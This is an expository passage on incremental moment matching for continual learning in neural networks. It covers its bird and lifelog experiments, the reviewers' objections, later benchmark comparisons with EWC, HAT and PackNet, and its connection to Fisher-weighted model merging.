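Another experiment started with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The new task was to identify 200 bird species from about 6,000 photographs in the CUB collection. Each task had its own output layer, so the tester had to specify which task an image came from.

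Separate output layers make merging difficult because the ImageNet network has no bird layer to average with. Lee and colleagues made one by training only a new output layer on the birds and leaving the rest of AlexNet unchanged. They then merged this network with one trained on the birds using LwF, so the experiment tests IMM as an addition to LwF.

They also report gains over earlier LwF results, but these gains are inconsistent, so the absolute accuracies are a better guide. The LwF figures below are from *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), which introduced the method.

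| Method | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| Mean-IMM, α = 0.5 | 56.20 | 56.73 |
| Mode-IMM, α = 0.99 | 55.08 | 59.08 |

Mean-IMM scored about a point lower on the birds but 1.5 points higher on ImageNet. Mode-IMM scored higher on both, though only by 0.4 points on ImageNet. The unchanged AlexNet scored 57.0 on ImageNet in the LwF experiments, so none of these methods lost much accuracy on the old task. Even ordinary fine-tuning still scored 50.9, so there was far less forgetting to prevent than in the disjoint digit test.

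Mode-IMM multiplies each network's share, α, by its Fisher values, so the ratio of 0.99 does not mean that the method almost discarded the ImageNet network. Lee and colleagues thought that the two networks' Fisher values were on different scales because the datasets differ so much in size. If the ImageNet values were 99 times as large, for example, shares of 0.01 and 0.99 would give the two networks equal influence. After a correction for scale, mode-IMM performed about the same as mean-IMM. Equal shares therefore do not always give the networks equal influence in mode-IMM, and finding a better ratio requires some way to measure performance on the old task.

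The network never uses the bird layer for ImageNet images, so the layer's Fisher values for the old task are zero, and mode-IMM copies the layer from the new network. This worked badly, so Lee and colleagues used a rescaled plain average for that layer instead.

### Lifelog

The last experiment used the Google Glass video again. The system trained new networks on the same schedule as in the dual-memory work, but merged each one with its predecessors. The first network started from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and each later one started from the network before it.

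Mode-IMM scored 77.14 per cent on location, 75.76 on sub-location and 54.07 on activity. Compared with the dual memory architecture, it was a point lower on location, 3.4 points higher on sub-location and about a point higher on activity. It also scored about a point higher for each of the three participants. Mean-IMM, with 77.60, 73.78 and 52.74, was roughly level with the dual memory architecture. With so few participants, the differences are too small to rank the methods. But a single merged network did about as well as an ensemble with a fast memory attached, and took a fraction of the computing resources to run.

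## How incremental moment matching was received, tested and reused

The NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) gave the IMM paper a spotlight in 2017, a short talk that a minority of accepted papers received. The conference also published two reviews of the paper, one favourable and one more doubtful.

Reviewer 1 found the techniques simple but well motivated, and asked one question: how the team had kept the mode-IMM calculation stable, since it in effect divides by the Fisher values. In the published version, Lee and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator. If a weight has no Fisher information for either task, the constant makes the merged weight zero. That should do little harm, because such a weight hardly affects either network's predictions.

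Reviewer 2 objected that the tasks were "extremely related" because they always shared either the kind of input or some of the classes. The objection is largely right. Both halves of disjoint MNIST contain handwritten digits, and all the shuffled MNIST tasks have the same ten classes. The bird experiment goes from a set of photographs that includes birds to one that contains only birds. Other researchers were already testing on sequences of different Atari games. Reviewer 2 added that LwF could already handle tasks with similar inputs. Lee and colleagues write in their appendix that LwF did poorly in their earlier experiments, but they give no figures.

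Reviewer 2 also pointed out that a network can avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything new, and asked how well IMM learns later tasks. IMM puts little or no constraint on the new network's learning before the merge, and Lee and colleagues note that this unmerged network does better on its own task than the merged one. But a user who keeps the unmerged networks has to know which one to run on each image, so the merged network's score matters more. The paper has no evidence on whether IMM learns later tasks well when the tasks are very different.

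The last complaint came from Reviewer 2, who considered weight transfer a poor starting point when two problems are of different kinds and wanted the limitation stated in the main text. The published main text calls weight transfer "critical" and acknowledges that mode-IMM's assumptions can fail when tasks differ, but the blunter warning is only in the appendix. Lee and colleagues never say which pairs of tasks weight transfer suits. Reviewer 2 still found weight transfer with averaging promising for some interesting cases.

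### Two-task tests under stricter rules

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, tested IMM under rules that reflect practical use. The system could not keep old data or use later tasks to choose its settings, and updates could not require more computation as tasks accumulated. They divided ten classes from each of nine image collections into two tasks, with either five classes in each or nine in the first and one in the second. As in disjoint MNIST, the network had to choose among all ten classes.

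The table gives accuracies in per cent for the six collections on which they could run IMM. Each figure is the worst result across several splits of the same type.

| Collection | Mode-IMM, 5 + 5 | EWC, 5 + 5 | Mode-IMM, 9 + 1 | EWC, 9 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 84 | 50 | 87 | 99 |
| Arabic digits | 91 | 40 | 91 | 99 |
| Devanagari letters | 73 | 40 | 85 | 88 |
| Clothing | 70 | 55 | 78 | 85 |
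| House numbers | 56 | 28 | 60 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 32 | 43 | 36 |

On the equal splits, mode-IMM scored far higher than EWC on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where both did badly, so IMM's advantage on disjoint MNIST carried over to other data. Its MNIST score was lower than the 92 per cent Lee and colleagues had reported. Pfülb and Gepperth attribute this to the original experiment's use of a network already known to suit all ten digits, whereas they chose theirs using only the first task. Reporting the worst of eight splits also lowers the score.

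Adding a single class went less well. Mode-IMM scored 87 per cent on MNIST, while a network that recognized nine digits perfectly and never learned the tenth would score about 90. EWC beat IMM on four of the six collections with these splits, although Pfülb and Gepperth conclude that IMM clearly outperformed the other methods. EWC's figures come from stopping its training at the best moment, which requires old data to identify. At the end of training it scored only 71 per cent on MNIST. But IMM had similar help, because Pfülb and Gepperth chose α by testing merged networks on both tasks.

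They could not find a way around this. The best mixing ratio could not be predicted from the relative sizes of the two tasks, so using IMM meant breaking the rule against keeping old data. The Fisher calculations could also take more than four hours and 8 gigabytes of memory, though they acknowledged that the software may have been the cause. They called IMM effective but "unfeasible in practice". They suggested keeping a small sample of old images for choosing α, which seems reasonable because small changes in α made little difference to accuracy.

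It is unclear whether Pfülb and Gepperth used weight transfer. They write that they did, but also that they re-initialised the weights before the second task. The scores suggest that they did use it, given how badly IMM performs without it.

They also tried two tasks that differed only in the order of the pixels, as in shuffled MNIST. Neither the methods tested nor plain training forgot the first task. A short sequence of shuffled tasks is therefore a weak test, which makes IMM's tie with EWC on shuffled MNIST less informative.

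### Longer sequences of tasks

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) compared IMM with other methods on a sequence of eight image collections, including digits, clothing, faces and traffic signs. They repeated the comparison with the collections in ten random orders. Each task had its own output layer, and the researchers told the network which one to use during testing.

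Serrà and colleagues' own method, hard attention to the task (HAT), learns a mask for each task that switches units on or off. It then blocks changes to the weights between units that earlier tasks use. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they used a forgetting ratio, which is 0 if the network matches joint training and −1 if it does no better than random guessing. They also ran a sequence of ten tasks made from the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

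| Method | Two collections | Eight collections | Ten CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Mean-IMM | −0.12 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Mode-IMM | −0.11 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| All layers frozen except the last | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Plain training | −0.20 | −0.66 | −0.30 |

After two tasks, both forms of IMM were close to EWC. After eight tasks, mean-IMM had lost 42 per cent of the above-chance accuracy that joint training achieved, about as much as a network with every layer frozen except the last. On the CIFAR tasks, mean-IMM did no better than plain training and worse than mode-IMM, though it did better than mode-IMM on the eight collections.

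Serrà and colleagues chose each method's settings by searching on one task order, then used them for all ten orders. Such a search has to measure performance on old tasks, so IMM had help that a user without old data would lack. Serrà and colleagues thought the variety and number of tasks had made α, which sets each task's share, harder to choose. Part of the difficulty is that more tasks mean more shares to set. Because the shares must add up to 1, two tasks leave one number to choose and eight tasks leave seven. Lee and colleagues had already simplified the search for three tasks by giving the first two equal shares.

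Serrà and colleagues also compared HAT's 99.0 per cent on split MNIST with IMM's 94.1. The comparison is unfair to IMM, because IMM had to choose among all ten digits while HAT knew which five to choose from.

Matthias De Lange and colleagues ran a larger comparison for *A continual learning survey*, again with a separate output layer for each task. They used three sequences:

- Tiny ImageNet: ten tasks of 20 randomly chosen classes each, with equal amounts of data.
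- iNaturalist: ten groups of living things, such as birds, fungi and insects, with between 5 and 314 classes per group.
- RecogSeq: eight very different tasks, from flowers and cars to human actions, letters and house numbers.

The table shows each method's best average accuracy, in per cent, at the end of each sequence. PackNet gives every task its own subset of weights and then freezes them. Memory aware synapses (MAS) resembles EWC but estimates a weight's importance from its effect on the network's outputs, which requires no labels.

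| Method | Tiny ImageNet | iNaturalist | RecogSeq |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 55.96 | 60.61 | 64.88 |
| MAS | 48.98 | 54.59 | 45.72 |
| EWC | 45.13 | 54.02 | 42.01 |
| LwF | 48.11 | 48.02 | 30.59 |
| Mode-IMM | 42.41 | 55.61 | 34.45 |
| Mean-IMM | 32.42 | 49.82 | 31.43 |

Mode-IMM came second on iNaturalist but was 30 points behind PackNet on RecogSeq. Both sequences started from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so the starting network cannot explain the difference. The RecogSeq tasks have much less in common than the iNaturalist tasks, which fits Reviewer 2's worry about tasks that are too different.

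The Tiny ImageNet results also support the reviewer's point about learning. On the standard network, mode-IMM's accuracy on a task later fell by only about 1 point on average, compared with 7.5 points for EWC. Yet its final accuracy was 36.9 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for EWC. The merged network must already have been weaker on each new task just after learning it, so a low forgetting score alone is weak evidence that a method works.

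De Lange and colleagues wanted to choose settings without using data from old tasks. They started each method with its strongest protection for old tasks and relaxed it until accuracy on the new task was within 20 per cent of that achieved by unrestricted training. They could not apply this procedure to IMM with L2-transfer because they found no setting that specifically controlled forgetting. The procedure suits methods that restrain training, whereas IMM balances old and new tasks mainly afterwards, in the merge.

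HAT has also had trouble with long task sequences. According to *AdaHAT* (2026), methods of this kind work well while the network has spare capacity but degrade drastically once earlier tasks have used it up. AdaHAT allows small changes to the weights HAT would have frozen, and it outperformed HAT, especially on long sequences. IMM doesn't run out of free weights in this way, but each new task leaves a smaller share of the merge for the others.

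### Beyond the diagonal approximation

Lee and colleagues had attributed EWC's failure on disjoint MNIST partly to its "diagonal" approximation, which uses a single Fisher value for each weight. They suggested a matrix Gaussian distribution instead, which can represent some of the interactions between weights. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) tried an approximation of this form in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, but they used it in a penalty during training, as in EWC, rather than for merging.

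For each layer, they replaced the full table of interactions with two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (a Kronecker product) gives an estimate of the interaction between each pair of weights. A layer with 800 inputs and 800 outputs has 640,000 weights, so its full table would have about 410 billion entries, while the two matrices together have 1.28 million. The method still ignores interactions between layers.

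Ritter and colleagues also kept a single running approximation of the posterior, whereas EWC adds a separate penalty for every task. On a sequence of 50 shuffled MNIST tasks, their method averaged over 90 per cent accuracy with a small network, nearly matching joint training. On five different image collections it averaged 85.4 per cent, against 83.0 for EWC. EWC with the same two matrices per layer scored 85.3, so nearly all of that gain came from the better treatment of interactions.

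On disjoint MNIST, however, the new approximation was only slightly better than the diagonal one, and neither matched IMM. The diagonal approximation was therefore not the main reason for EWC's poor result there. Ritter and colleagues also got much better results from EWC than Lee and colleagues had reported, after trying a wide range of penalty strengths and lowering the learning rate on the second task to keep training stable. IMM still led on this test, but by less than the original comparison had shown.

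### From IMM to model merging

Model merging later became a way to combine copies of a large pretrained network that different people had fine-tuned. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, proposed the following rule for each weight:

θ = Σ λᵢFᵢθᵢ / Σ λᵢFᵢ

Here θᵢ is the weight's value in network i, Fᵢ is its Fisher information and λᵢ is the network's share. For two networks with shares of 1 − α and α, this is the mode-IMM formula. If all the Fisher values are equal, it becomes the weighted average of mean-IMM. Matena and Raffel's reasoning is also similar, since they approximate each network's posterior with a Gaussian and look for weights that are probable under all of the Gaussians at once.

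Matena and Raffel do not cite Lee and colleagues. They discuss EWC as an earlier use of the same approximation, and nothing in their paper suggests that IMM influenced it. They also believed they were the first to show transfer between tasks by averaging trained networks. IMM had merged networks from different tasks four years earlier, but its purpose was to keep both skills, whereas their claim is about using one task to improve performance on another.

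In one test, they merged five fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. Fisher merging did better than plain averaging on all three datasets, and about as well as running all five networks and averaging their predictions, with a fifth of the computation. In another, they merged a model for a textual reasoning task called RTE with models for other language tasks. Merging always helped, and with the most useful partner task the merged model reached 73.4 per cent accuracy. Estimating the Fisher values from only 256 examples still gave 72.7 per cent, so the calculation that troubled Pfülb and Gepperth can be done with much less computation.

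The Fisher values did not always help. On a task of identifying relations in computer science papers, plain averaging scored 81.7 and Fisher merging 81.3, a difference within the variation between runs. Matena and Raffel also still chose the shares by trial and error. For the RTE tests, they tried 50 settings and kept the one that did best on a set of labelled examples. Trial and error is easier to justify here than in continual learning, because they cared about only one target task and had data for it.

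Matena and Raffel's closest test to the original forgetting problem built on work by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, who averaged a pretrained image network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This averaging recovers some of the accuracy lost on the original task during fine-tuning, and it is mean-IMM with pretraining as task 1. When Matena and Raffel used Fisher values in the average, accuracy on ImageNet was about 1 per cent higher when the two sets of weights were mixed in the proportion that worked best on the new data.

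All these methods, like IMM, rely on a shared starting point. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained network only modestly, so a unit that responds to negative words, for example, keeps its position and roughly the same role in every copy. Averaging then combines versions of the same unit. IMM uses weight transfer for this purpose, but each network starts from the previous one's weights, so the last can end up far from the first. When many copies of one pretrained network are fine-tuned separately, each is only one training run away from the same start. Even then, Matena and Raffel warn that Fisher merging may work less well if the networks are far apart, because a Fisher value describes only the immediate surroundings of one set of weights.

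Other merging rules have followed, and *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) summarises several of them. For each linear layer, regression mean (RegMean) uses

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix in network i and Xᵢ contains the layer's inputs. This has the same shape as the mode-IMM formula, with a matrix in place of the separate Fisher values. The matrix records how the inputs vary together, much like one of the two matrices that Ritter and colleagues used.

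TIES-merging deals with a different problem, which is that averaging can partly cancel the changes that different tasks make to the same weight. If one task raises a weight by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.3, a plain average raises it by only 0.1. TIES-merging first discards very small changes, then chooses a direction for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example it would keep the increase of 0.5 and discard the second task's change, so some changes are still lost when tasks conflict.

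### The lab's later work on continual learning

Zhang's lab went on to other approaches. The 2020 paper by Taehyeong Kim, Zhang and others, which the SNU Biointelligence Lab lists among BabyMind's publications, builds on adaptive resonance theory. Models of this family compare each input with their stored categories and create a new category if none matches well enough, so new knowledge can go into new units instead of overwriting old ones. This approach is closer than IMM to the "restructuring of models" that Zhang had called for in 2013. The lab's BabyMind page does not mention IMM. In 2024 the lab took up continual vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent that follows verbal directions has to keep learning as its surroundings change.
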